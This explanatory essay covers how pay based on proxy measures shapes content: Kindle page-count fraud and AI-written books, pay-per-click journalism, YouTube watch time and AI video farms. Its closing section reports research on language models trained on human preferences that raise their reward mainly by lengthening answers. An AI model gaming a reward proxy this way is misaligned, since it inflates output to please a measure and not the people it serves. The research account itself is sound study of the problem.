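Amazon expected authors to inflate their page counts. Engadget's *Amazon will pay some authors based on how many pages you read* (2015) explains that the company calculates a normalized count using a standard font, line height and spacing, so larger type does not produce more pages. The Court of Chancery tried much the same thing in 1596, when it required fifteen lines on every sheet.

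Layout still made some difference. Packer calculated that a page held about 187 words in one novel and about 162 in a non-fiction book, probably because the second had bullet points and extra space between paragraphs. In his own guide to blogging, which had over 150 images, he found that each image counted for about half a page. A screenshot might well help the reader more than 90 words explaining a step, but Packer wrote that he would rather add the words if he were thinking only of the pay.

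The bigger weakness was how Amazon counted pages read. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* (April 2016) that the service recorded only the furthest page a reader had reached. Scammers could publish a thousand-page book, trick readers into jumping to the end and collect payment for all of it. A commenter on his post described one trick, a link near the front that promised an English translation and led to the last pages.

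Kindle Unlimited paid 0.48 cents a page that month, according to Packer's *Kindle Unlimited KENP rate for April holds steady trend at $0.0048*. At that rate, one jump through a thousand-page book earned $4.80, and a jump through 3,000 pages would have earned $14.40, more than the subscriber paid for the month.

Schneier thought the fraud did not affect Amazon's profits because the fund was fixed, so the scammers' money came from other authors. But Packer reports that Amazon raised April's fund from $12 million to $14.9 million. Amazon may therefore have absorbed part of the loss, though it may have had other reasons for adding the money.

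Some authors padded real books instead. The blog Isegoria quotes a magazine report on "book stuffers", who published books of hundreds of pages, some of them gibberish. The most-read authors could also receive monthly bonuses of up to $25,000, so extra pages could increase both an author's pay for pages read and the chance of a bonus.

In early 2016 Amazon introduced a second version of the normalized page count, meant to deal with extra spacing, and a cap on payouts. Written Word Media reports that some authors' counts changed by up to 10 percent. Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners' Lending Library* (2019) reproduces an Amazon help page that gives the cap as 3,000 pages per customer per title. Vappingo's guide *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads*, updated in September 2026, still lists that cap. It limits what a scammer can collect from one reader of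 one book, but a fake book of a thousand pages is well under the limit.

Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 and kept the price at 11.99 dollars a month (Campbell, 2026, *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*; McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). It still pays for the first time a subscriber reads a page, or now listens to it. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* forbids authors from offering subscribers money, gifts or bonus content as a reward for reading. An author therefore can't promise a free story to anyone who reaches the last page, but the rule does not itself limit how much bonus material a book may contain. Amazon reports that authors in the programme earned 67 million dollars in June 2026.

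### Books written with AI

Until recently, anyone who wanted to fill a thousand pages had to write them, copy them or use gibberish. A language model can now write a readable novel for almost nothing. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 genre novels self-published between January 2023 and March 2026. The software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20 percent of the novels, but those novels earned only 11.3 percent of revenue in the period around their launch.

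Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of books in the sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold. This comparison probably exaggerates how crowded the market became, because the sample contains only books published since 2023. It therefore starts nearly empty and accumulates older titles, which tend to sell less than new ones.

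Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. On that measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. The drop therefore isn't just the result of adding poor sellers to the average.

In genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, books without AI text lost more ground to books with substantial AI text. Their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller than in other genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to subscribers drawing on a shared pool, where every new book competes for the same loans. Subscribers can also try an unfamiliar author at no extra cost, which may matter too. But genres differ in many other ways that could affect the result. The sales data also do not include pages read, so the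 study cannot show how much of Amazon's fund went to AI-written books.

The study also doesn't report whether those books were longer, but it does measure how many books authors released. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. This is closer to Fanthorpe's approach than to the book stuffers', and the page rate gives authors little reason to prefer one huge book to several ordinary ones. The study mentions an extreme case, an author known as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. That works out to more than one novel every two days, with average sales of about 250 copies per novel.

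## News articles paid by the click

The publisher of a printed newspaper can't tell which articles sold it, because readers buy them all together. A news site can count how many people open each article, and it earns advertising money from every visit, as *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some sites have therefore tied writers' pay to clicks.

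Gawker Media, a blog publisher, began paying writers by page views partly to stop padding. It had been paying them 12 dollars a post, or 200 dollars for a feature. In a December 2007 memo, reproduced in Gawker's *Denton to pay bloggers based on traffic*, managers wrote that the lower rate had rewarded "mind-numbing frequency" and the higher one "the padding of perfectly good, short items". From January 2008, writers earned the higher of their base pay and a set rate for the month's page views. At five dollars per thousand views, someone with a base of 2,000 dollars earned a bonus only after 400,000 views. Salmon wrote in *Blogonomics* that predicting which posts would become popular was nearly impossible, so the scheme might end up rewarding "the lucky, rather than the good".

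Gawker suspended the scheme later that year, when views were expected to rise while advertising revenue fell, according to Salmon. Nieman Lab's *With ad revenue up 35%, Gawker Media returns to pageview bonuses* (2009) reports that the company brought bonuses back the next summer, with a target for each writer. Forbes also paid many of its outside contributors by audience. In 2013 its chief operating officer described a rate for each unique visitor, with more for visitors who returned within the month (*The Forbes contributor model*). The extra payment for returning visitors at least gave contributors a reason to care whether people liked what they had clicked on.

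### The Kenyan trial

Balbuzanov and colleagues tested how paying by the click changed articles at the Kenyan news site that paid its writers 100 shillings an article. The site aimed to supply local news and made its money from advertising. Freelancers chose their own subjects and sent in articles of up to 500 words, which editors published if they met a minimum standard.

The trial ran for five months from September 2017 and randomly assigned 217 writers to three groups. The first group of 72 kept the old contract, 74 moved to pay per click, and 71 could choose either contract but could not switch later. The writers did not know they were in an experiment, and the editors did not know which contract each writer had.

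The rate per click varied with an article's total views. An article earned nothing below 400 views, 50 shillings at 400 and 100 shillings at 800. Each further thousand views added only 12 shillings.

| Views | Pay per article (shillings) | Pay per click (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 800 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 114 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 210 |

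The firm chose these rates so that, on past traffic, the average article would earn about as much as before, but earnings would have varied widely between articles. Of the past articles the firm used for this calculation, 27 percent would have earned nothing, 44 percent less than 100 shillings, and nearly 11 percent at least 200.

Balbuzanov and colleagues also had six months of data from before the trial, so they could compare how much each group changed. The next table gives their estimates for the writers moved to pay per click.

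| Outcome | Control average | Estimated change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 | −74 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 | +107 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 | +297 |
| Earnings per article (shillings) | 100 | +54 | +54 |
| Earnings per writer per day (shillings) | 62 | −30 | −49 |
| Minutes spent preparing an article | 31 | +8 | +25 |

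The site got more views to sell to advertisers and paid its writers less for them. The writers earned more per article but only about half as much overall. Balbuzanov and colleagues say views per article tripled, but an increase of 297 percent nearly quadruples them.

These percentages imply a quarter as many articles with four times the views each, which would leave daily views roughly unchanged, but daily views were estimated to have doubled. This is probably partly because each percentage compares the change with the control group's average. In the six months before the trial, the writers moved to pay per click had produced 74 articles each, against 59 in the control group, so a fall of 0.46 articles a day was less than 74 percent of their usual output. The directions of the effects are more reliable than their exact sizes. The fall in articles held up in every check, but in one check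 the gain in daily views shrank to 547 and was no longer statistically significant.

### More politics and less local news

Writers on pay per click mostly changed what they wrote about. The share of their articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, compared with a share of 35 percent in the control group. The share about local stories fell by 19 points as they wrote more national ones. The firm had set out to provide local news, but it now paid these writers only for clicks, and a story about one county has fewer potential readers than a story about the president. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect.

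The tone changed too. Headlines contained 17 percent fewer positive words, though no more negative ones. Balbuzanov and colleagues scored each article's text by subtracting its negative words from its positive words and dividing by its length, and on this measure the articles became 58 percent more negative. They also report an 83 percent rise in toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language as rated by a classifier, but the control average was only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rise nearly disappeared in one of the checks.

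Editors rated every article from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, with instructions to ignore its likely popularity. The ratings barely changed, so by these standards the extra eight minutes of preparation made the journalism neither better nor worse. More readers opened the articles, which may mean they preferred the new mix of topics. But Capozza and colleagues point out that people also click on things that don't serve their longer-term interests, so clicks are a doubtful guide to what they want.

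Length seems to have changed little, probably because neither contract paid for words. The 500-word limit ruled out very long articles, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the average article had only 213 words and most writers had plenty of room to add more. The site counted a view when somebody opened the page, even if they left after one sentence. This weakness also helps explain why YouTube moved from clicks to watch time.

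The evidence on length is limited, though. In an early draft of *Media and motivation*, Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström (2019) estimated that pay per click added 48 words to an article, with a margin of error from about 40 words fewer to 140 more. The trial therefore found no clear sign of padding, but could have missed a moderate amount.

### Why writers published less

Balbuzanov and colleagues explain the fall in output by the risk that writers now faced. In their model, a writer chooses how many articles to write, $n$, and how much extra effort to put into each, $e$. An article attracts $m$ views on average without extra effort, and $m + e$ with it. The actual number also depends on luck, with variance $\sigma^2$. If every view pays $\beta$, the writer maximizes

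$$n\beta(m+e) - c_1 n e^2 - c_2 n^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta^2\sigma^2 n$$

The first term is expected pay, the second is the cost of extra effort, and the third is the cost of writing many articles. The parameters $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how steeply those costs rise. The last term is a deduction for uncertainty, which is larger for a more risk-averse writer (a higher $\rho$). A fixed fee removes the uncertainty, but extra effort earns nothing, so the writer makes no extra effort.

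Under pay per click, the best level of effort is $\beta/2c_1$, and the best number of articles is

$$n^{*} = \frac{1}{2c_2}\left(\beta m + \frac{\beta^2}{4c_1} - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta^2\sigma^2\right)$$

or zero if the bracket is negative. The bracket is what one article is worth to the writer. Its first part, $\beta m$, equals the old fee, because the firm tried to keep average pay the same. The second part is what the writer gains from extra effort after subtracting its cost. Output falls when the deduction for risk is larger than that gain.

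In an invented example, extra effort raises an article's average pay from 100 to 150 shillings, but the writer would need 25 shillings to make up for the effort and would give up another 45 to avoid the uncertainty. The article is then worth only 80 shillings to the writer, who writes 20 percent fewer articles as a result. Each article gets 50 percent more views, so total views rise by 20 percent. This leaves the site better off and the writer worse off, which is roughly what happened in Kenya.

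To test this explanation, Balbuzanov and colleagues used a survey from before the trial, in which 127 of the writers rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Pay per click sharply reduced the output of the cautious writers and had little effect on the others. The gain in views per article did not differ between the cautious writers and the others, as the model predicts. Among writers who could choose how they were paid, only 31 percent took pay per click. The researchers' 2019 draft found that writers more willing to take risks were more likely to choose it, but that analysis covered just 36 writers.

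Risk probably explains only part of the drop in output. The firm matched average pay across all articles, but not for each writer. Someone whose reports on county affairs usually got 300 views went from earning 100 shillings an article to nothing, and had good reason to stop even if they liked taking risks. The model leaves this out because it assumes the same rate for every view, with no threshold at 400. In the trial, writers who already covered politics or national news reduced their output less than others did, which gives some support to this second explanation.

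A contract that included a fixed fee would have reduced both problems. The trial's registration, *Media and Motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2017), describes a smaller fixed fee plus a bonus for every click, but the contract that writers received had no fixed fee.

The formula also makes the rise in views somewhat surprising. A writer earned 200 shillings in total for two articles with 800 views each, slightly more than for one article with 9,000. A writer who could control an article's views exactly would therefore have aimed for 800. But writers were poor at predicting their views, and even those in the control group were wrong by about 6,200 views on average. Choosing a subject with a very large audience may have been the safest way to get past 800.

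### Whether other sites would see the same

The trial took place at one site during an unusual period. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017, the Supreme Court annulled it, and a second vote followed in October. Both groups of writers worked during the same events, so the election alone can't explain the difference between them, but it probably helps explain why politics paid. The gap in views was widest in the first three months. In a quieter year, writers might have turned to entertainment instead.

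Moving every writer to pay per click might also have had a smaller effect than moving some of them. Editors often rejected articles that duplicated earlier ones, so writers paid per click who raced to cover politics may have pushed the control group towards other subjects. The control group's share of political articles did fall, which widened the gap between the groups. Some of the extra views may have come from people who would otherwise have read a control writer's article. After the trial the firm moved everyone to a revised version of pay per click, but Balbuzanov and colleagues don't report what happened next.

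The results for the group that could choose are a further reason for caution. Their output fell by 0.35 articles a day, more than half the control average, although most of them kept the old contract. Having to make a permanent choice before submitting another article may have discouraged some of them from writing. Chance may also have contributed, because a few people did most of the writing. According to the 2019 draft, 13 writers had produced half of the site's articles shortly before the trial.

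*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) reports another effect of paying for clicks. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelancers to summarize scientific research for the public, usually for about $20, and each could earn a $5 bonus. For some, the bonus depended on whether a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and for others, on whether a reader clicked to learn more or expected the summary to be widely shared.

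Freelancers with a bonus for clicks or sharing wrote shorter summaries that contained a smaller amount of accurate information about the research, though no more false information. They also used more than twice as many question marks and exclamation marks. The click bonus raised the share of readers who asked for more information from 20 to 25 percent, and those who did so learned more. But when readers saw only the summary, their scores on questions about the research were six to seven percentage points lower.

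Here the unit of pay made the text shorter. Readers have less reason to click if a summary answers all their questions, so a writer paid by the click has a motive to leave something out. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the money, because the freelancers also received different written instructions, such as to "stimulate readers to read more". Serra-Garcia found broadly similar results when GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote 360 summaries with different objectives and no bonus.

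## YouTube videos rewarded for watch time

YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators, who can earn a living if the site recommends their videos widely. Until March 2012, its recommendation system favoured videos that attracted clicks, so, as at the Kenyan news site, creators could profit from viewers who soon left.

Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a picture of a punch and a title about a knockout, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try another video, and the software counted every click as a success.

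On 15 March 2012, YouTube began giving more weight to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. It had previously tracked only the first 30 seconds of a view and now tracked two to three minutes, according to MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012). In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it wanted to suggest videos that led to longer sessions on the site, so what people watched next also counted.

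Views fell by about 20 percent in one day. Goodrow remembered a call from a creator who had quit his job to make misleading videos and now feared he could not pay his mortgage. In May, Softpedia (2012) reported that people were watching an average of 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January and 2.96 in March 2011.

These figures don't show that the videos were longer. Suppose a viewer opens two misleading clips, leaves each after ten seconds, and then watches a four-minute video to the end. That makes three views with an average of about a minute and a half. If YouTube recommends that video first, there is only one view, lasting four minutes. The number of views falls by two thirds and the average nearly triples, with the same videos available.

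It is less clear whether people spent more time on the site. MediaPost put total viewing in March 2012 at 57 percent above the previous year, but Softpedia reported that it had fallen since January. According to figures from the audience-measurement company comScore in VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride*, the average viewer watched 419 minutes in September 2012, compared with 378 a year earlier. But the average was already 418 in February, before the change, and rose to 525 in July before dropping back. Swings that large make it hard to credit the new ranking with a lasting gain.

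### Two reasons to make a video longer

YouTube said that people watch longer when they are happier with what they have found. On this view, if long videos do well, it is because viewers choose to keep watching. The company told creators that making a video shorter or longer would not help by itself, and gave the example of a comedy sketch that drags on too long.

Adding material to a video can drive viewers away, but it can also increase watch time even when viewers watch a smaller share of the video. Tubefilter (2021) reported that a user asked whether watching half of a five-minute video was better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. By watch time alone, the longer video does better, with 3 minutes to 2.5, although its viewers skip 70 percent of it. Goodrow replied that it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying. Watch time alone doesn't measure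 satisfaction, just as Amazon's count of pages read doesn't measure whether people enjoyed them.

The advertising rules gave creators a separate reason to make longer videos. For years, a video could have only one ad break unless it was at least ten minutes long, in which case it could have any number. In July 2020 YouTube lowered the threshold to eight minutes and turned on ads in the middle of all eligible videos, even for creators who had opted out, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos* still gives eight minutes as the minimum in 2026.

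Watch time rewards each extra minute that people watch, but the ten-minute advertising rule rewards creators for making a video that long, whether or not most viewers get that far. Fanthorpe had a similar reason to keep dictating until his novel was long enough. Input reported that the ten-minute rule led creators to stuff their videos with "filler", though it gave no measurements.

Some creators said they made longer videos for these reasons. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko said he had gone from making videos of six or seven minutes to ones of between 12 and 16, citing both the recommendation system and the additional ads. YouTube had also removed ads from some of his videos, and the extra income from the others helped make up for the loss.

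Whistle Sports, a video network, aimed for videos of seven to 12 minutes and said it was trying to generate watch time. Many videos in that range would have been too short for extra ad breaks, so qualifying for those breaks can't be the only reason it chose that length.

These accounts are good evidence that creators thought about length strategically, but they don't show that viewers disliked the longer videos. Ko found that people stayed with his longer videos better than with his shorter ones, and he thought this was because he had room for more jokes. If he was right, the extra minutes weren't padding, even though he added them partly for money.

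### A million German videos

Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the ten-minute threshold to study how the chance to show more ads affected what creators made. She collected about 1.3 million videos that German channels uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. Her main comparison covers 10,599 channels that carried ads and whose typical video was shorter than ten minutes before November 2015.

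That month YouTube launched a new tool for placing ad breaks. The old tool had offered extra breaks only in a small box that appeared once a video was long enough, so probably many creators had never noticed the option. The new tool always showed it.

Before the launch, there was no unusual cluster of videos around ten minutes. Afterwards many were just over ten minutes long, especially on channels whose earlier videos had been nearly that long. The share of videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes rose on channels with ads but not on those without. YouTube had been ranking by watch time since 2012, which doesn't easily explain why the cluster appeared in late 2015. Creators were evidently choosing lengths to suit the advertising rule.

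But many of them made little use of it. Kerkhof checked the ads on 500 of the channels and found that only about 21 percent of videos over the threshold had more than one ad break, up from 18 percent before the launch.

To test whether the extra ad breaks also changed creators' subjects, Kerkhof used the median length of each creator's videos before November 2015. She didn't just compare creators who lengthened their videos with those who didn't, because people who care more about money might be more likely both to make longer videos and to choose popular subjects. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes much more easily than someone who made three-minute ones. If creators didn't know about the threshold at the time, they hadn't chosen their usual length with it in mind.

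She counted a creator as having lengthened their videos if the share lasting ten to fourteen minutes rose by at least five percentage points. Each additional minute of earlier length made this 2.9 percentage points more likely. It also made a video after the launch 0.6 points less likely to cover a mainstream subject. If earlier length affected the choice of subject only by making the threshold easier to reach, then the effect of gaining the extra ad breaks is

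$$\frac{-0.6}{2.9} \approx -0.21$$

This is a fall of about 20 percentage points in the chance that a video covered a mainstream subject, from a baseline of about 45 percent. The simple comparison had shown almost no difference. The published version, Kerkhof (2024), reports the same fall.

The result depends on the assumption about earlier length, which Kerkhof tested in two ways. Creators with longer and shorter videos showed no clear difference in trend before the tool arrived, and she found little sign of an effect afterward on channels without ads. The result also depends on the definition of "mainstream", which covered any video with a keyword among the top 1 percent by views in its category that month. With a cut-off of half a percent, the fall was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

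Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers tolerate more ads when they have fewer alternatives. If a hundred channels cover the same popular game, a viewer annoyed by a third ad break can easily switch to another. A channel about an obscure hobby has fewer rivals, so it can show more ads before people leave. Consistent with this, channels that gained the option of extra breaks received more of their comments from the same people. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, pay per click drew writers towards the subject with the largest audience.

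Creators who gained the option uploaded about two more videos a month, mostly on less mainstream subjects, and made only slightly fewer mainstream videos. The whole effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra ads. Some subjects were also hard to stretch. Kerkhof found the most lengthening in videos about cars, pets and sports, and almost none in music or comedy, which makes Ko look like an exception.

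Views went up, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The simple comparison gives 20 percent. The method based on earlier lengths gives more than twice that, but its estimate becomes smaller and much less reliable when Kerkhof allows for each channel's own trend. An increase in views doesn't necessarily mean the videos were better. Kerkhof points out that YouTube takes a share of the ad revenue and may have favoured videos with more ad breaks. Ranking by watch time could also have helped longer videos.

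The share of ratings that were likes fell by four percentage points, from about 91 percent. Viewers may have disliked the longer videos, the less familiar subjects or the ads themselves. Kerkhof had no data on how long people watched, so she couldn't check whether they skipped the added minutes. Her study therefore gives strong evidence that a payment rule changed the length of videos, and weaker evidence that viewers were less satisfied. The change is also hard to describe as a simple decline, because viewers with unusual interests probably had more to watch.

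### Asking viewers what they thought

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube had already changed its recommendation system in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it tried to measure more directly than watch time did, using surveys, likes, dislikes and shares.

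According to Arab News, one version used answers from a large, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. A reward model learns from raters' choices in much the same way.

A survey can reveal a problem that watch time doesn't, such as a video that people finished but thought was too long. But survey answers are also a proxy. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that viewers of extreme political channels tend to approve of them. On one channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, likes on five recent videos outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to one. Groups of viewers could also punish a video by coordinating negative ratings.

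YouTube also developed an internal measure called "quality watch time", intended to give credit for something more constructive than keeping people on their phones. In 2019 it had not yet decided how the measure would work. YouTube declined to explain how it used its measures to rank videos, so outsiders could not tell how low a rating had to be to offset an extra minute of viewing.

Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that clicks and watch time remained important to YouTube alongside satisfaction surveys. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, despite what it says about satisfaction. YouTube also warned creators that ad breaks interrupting a video at a bad moment might earn less from May 2025.

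Watch time also still affects pay directly. YouTube divides part of its subscription revenue among creators according to how long subscribers watch and how many videos they view. In August 2026, YouTube announced that, from February 2027, new creators will need either 8,000 hours of watch time in a year or 20 million views of Shorts, its short vertical videos, in 90 days to share in ad and subscription revenue. A channel would need 96,000 views to reach 8,000 hours if viewers stay for five minutes on average, but 48,000 if they stay for ten.

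### Videos made in bulk with AI

A creator can also earn more by making more videos, and AI has made this very cheap. In late 2025 the company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels, the top hundred in each country. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that 278 of them posted only AI-generated videos. Together those channels had more than 63 billion views and earned an estimated 117 million dollars a year, or about 420,000 dollars per channel.

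Kapwing also found that low-quality AI videos made up about one in five of the Shorts that YouTube showed to a new account, according to The Current. Shorts are brief by design, so the people making these videos gain little from length. They can rely on volume instead, like the authors who release a novel every few days.

YouTube responded by restricting which channels can earn money. It already refused to pay for repetitive material, and in July 2025 it renamed this category "inauthentic content" and clarified that it includes mass-produced videos. Its examples include slideshows with little commentary and AI videos made from generic templates. YouTube can stop paying a whole channel for a violation. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme and its newest and most viewed videos.

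Clarified rules took effect on 16 July 2026, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) explains. They describe three kinds of material that cannot earn money:

- generic or repetitive videos, including near-identical ones made with AI or templates
- emotionally manipulative videos, such as staged-looking animal rescues, whether or not the creator used AI
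- videos in which AI-generated personas discuss sensitive subjects such as health, finance or law

YouTube still allows creators to earn money from AI-assisted videos that show originality. Matt Halprin, its head of trust and safety, said that AI could help people make more good videos, but that the same tools enabled "content farming". Applying the rules therefore requires judging a video's quality, which counts of views or minutes can't measure. The Lord Keeper's rule against unnecessary matter in short pleadings also had the advantage of addressing quality, and it too required somebody to read the document.

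That judgment can be mistaken. By June 2026, YouTube had shut down 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that asked viewers to identify low-quality AI videos (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. Viewers may find it hard to tell a person reading a script over stock footage from a program doing the same.

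In December 2026, YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated music from its subscription payouts so that more of the money would go to human artists. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, notes that this could raise more questions about where YouTube draws the line. One such question is whether a track still counts as fully AI-generated if a musician writes the lyrics and generates everything else.

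## Length as the main driver of reward in preference training

Researchers who trained language models on human preferences noticed early on that the answers got longer. In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model built from contractors' choices between pairs of summaries. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. People preferred the larger model's summaries to ones written by Reddit users 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after adjusting for length, so length explained some of the improvement, but less than half.

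*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that its reward model favoured length more than people did. Contractors made small edits to improve summaries. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8 percent of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures were 76.4 percent for people and 62.6 percent for the reward model.

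OpenAI paid these contractors by the hour, however many summaries they judged, so they had no financial reason to rush. Their instructions may have mattered more. For a later project on summarizing books, OpenAI asked raters to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the one that used its budget better. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that length then had no significant effect.

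Chatbot answers also grew longer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a toolkit for cheap experiments on preference training, the average answer went from 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it must mean characters because answers were limited to 300 tokens.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, a model named them in one sentence before training and wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each afterwards. Training on labels from an AI also lengthened output. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), summaries grew from 132 characters to 164 with AI labels, compared with 161 with human labels.

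Singhal and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had largely dismissed this growth as a side effect of the training algorithm. In 2023 they set out to measure how much of the rise in reward came from length.

### Three datasets and a small model

They started with versions of Llama-7B that developers had already trained on example answers, then trained them further on three sets of preference data, with a separate reward model for each. Llama-7B is an open model from Meta that is tiny by 2026 standards.

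| Dataset | Task | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions | Paid raters | 19,600 | 169 |
| Stack | Technical questions | Users' upvotes | 100,000 | 236 |
| RLCD | Conversation | The way each answer was produced | 40,000 | 45 |

In RLCD, a program asked a language model for a good answer and then for a bad one, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. It labeled the first answer as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

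The WebGPT labels came from an OpenAI project on answering questions using web searches. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a careful labelling process. Most raters had degrees, OpenAI paid them by the hour, and each comparison took about ten minutes. But the instructions tended to favour longer answers. Raters were to look first for unsupported claims, then at whether the answer addressed the question, then at whether it offered additional helpful information. They were to consider irrelevant material last, except in extreme cases.

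Training used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm at the time. The average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The Stack figure understates the growth because Singhal and colleagues stopped every test answer at about 256 tokens. The average was 257, so nearly all of the answers reached the limit. Several Stack answers in the paper's appendix break off mid-sentence.

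### Comparing answers of similar length

Scores rose during training on all three datasets. To find out how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that short answers score 1, long ones score 2, and 80 answers in 100 are short, so the average is 1.2. After training, 80 in 100 are long, and answers of either length score 0.1 more than before, so the average is 1.9. When answers of similar length are compared, the gain is only 0.1, or 14 percent of the total gain of 0.7. The other 0.6 comes from writing more long answers.

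| Dataset | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained when answers of the same length were compared. This comparison is shaky because few answers written after training were as short as those written before. So Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with three times the KL penalty, which kept answer lengths before and after training closer together on WebGPT. The share of the gain that remained was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. In an earlier version of their paper, they point out that in these runs an answer that was 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than training added at a fixed length.

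Stack may look better partly because of the length limit. Its answers started at around 200 tokens and had little room to grow, so higher scores had to come from something other than length. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to judge besides length.

Comparing answers of similar length removes the effect of length and also of anything that tends to come with it, such as a useful step that long answers include and short ones leave out. The 98 percent of the WebGPT gain that disappeared is therefore the most that length could account for, and some of it may have come from useful content.

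### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what an answer said:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of the target length scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, regardless of quality.

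A panel of AI judges from AlpacaFarm compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rate over the starting model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length as the reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length as the reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
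| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, chance can easily shift a win rate by two points or more, so the first two rows are effectively tied. The reward learned from thousands of preference labels did no better on this test than counting tokens.

Training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers. In the last row, for WebGPT, the model trained on the length reward won 56 percent of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won slightly less than half the time. This counts against the explanation that the judges simply picked the longer answer.

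Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages this because the starting model would rarely have written such text. Descriptive prose adds length with a smaller penalty. The third row fits this idea, since removing the penalty gave much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but lower win rates. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a crude reward could improve answers.

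### Attempts to stop the growth

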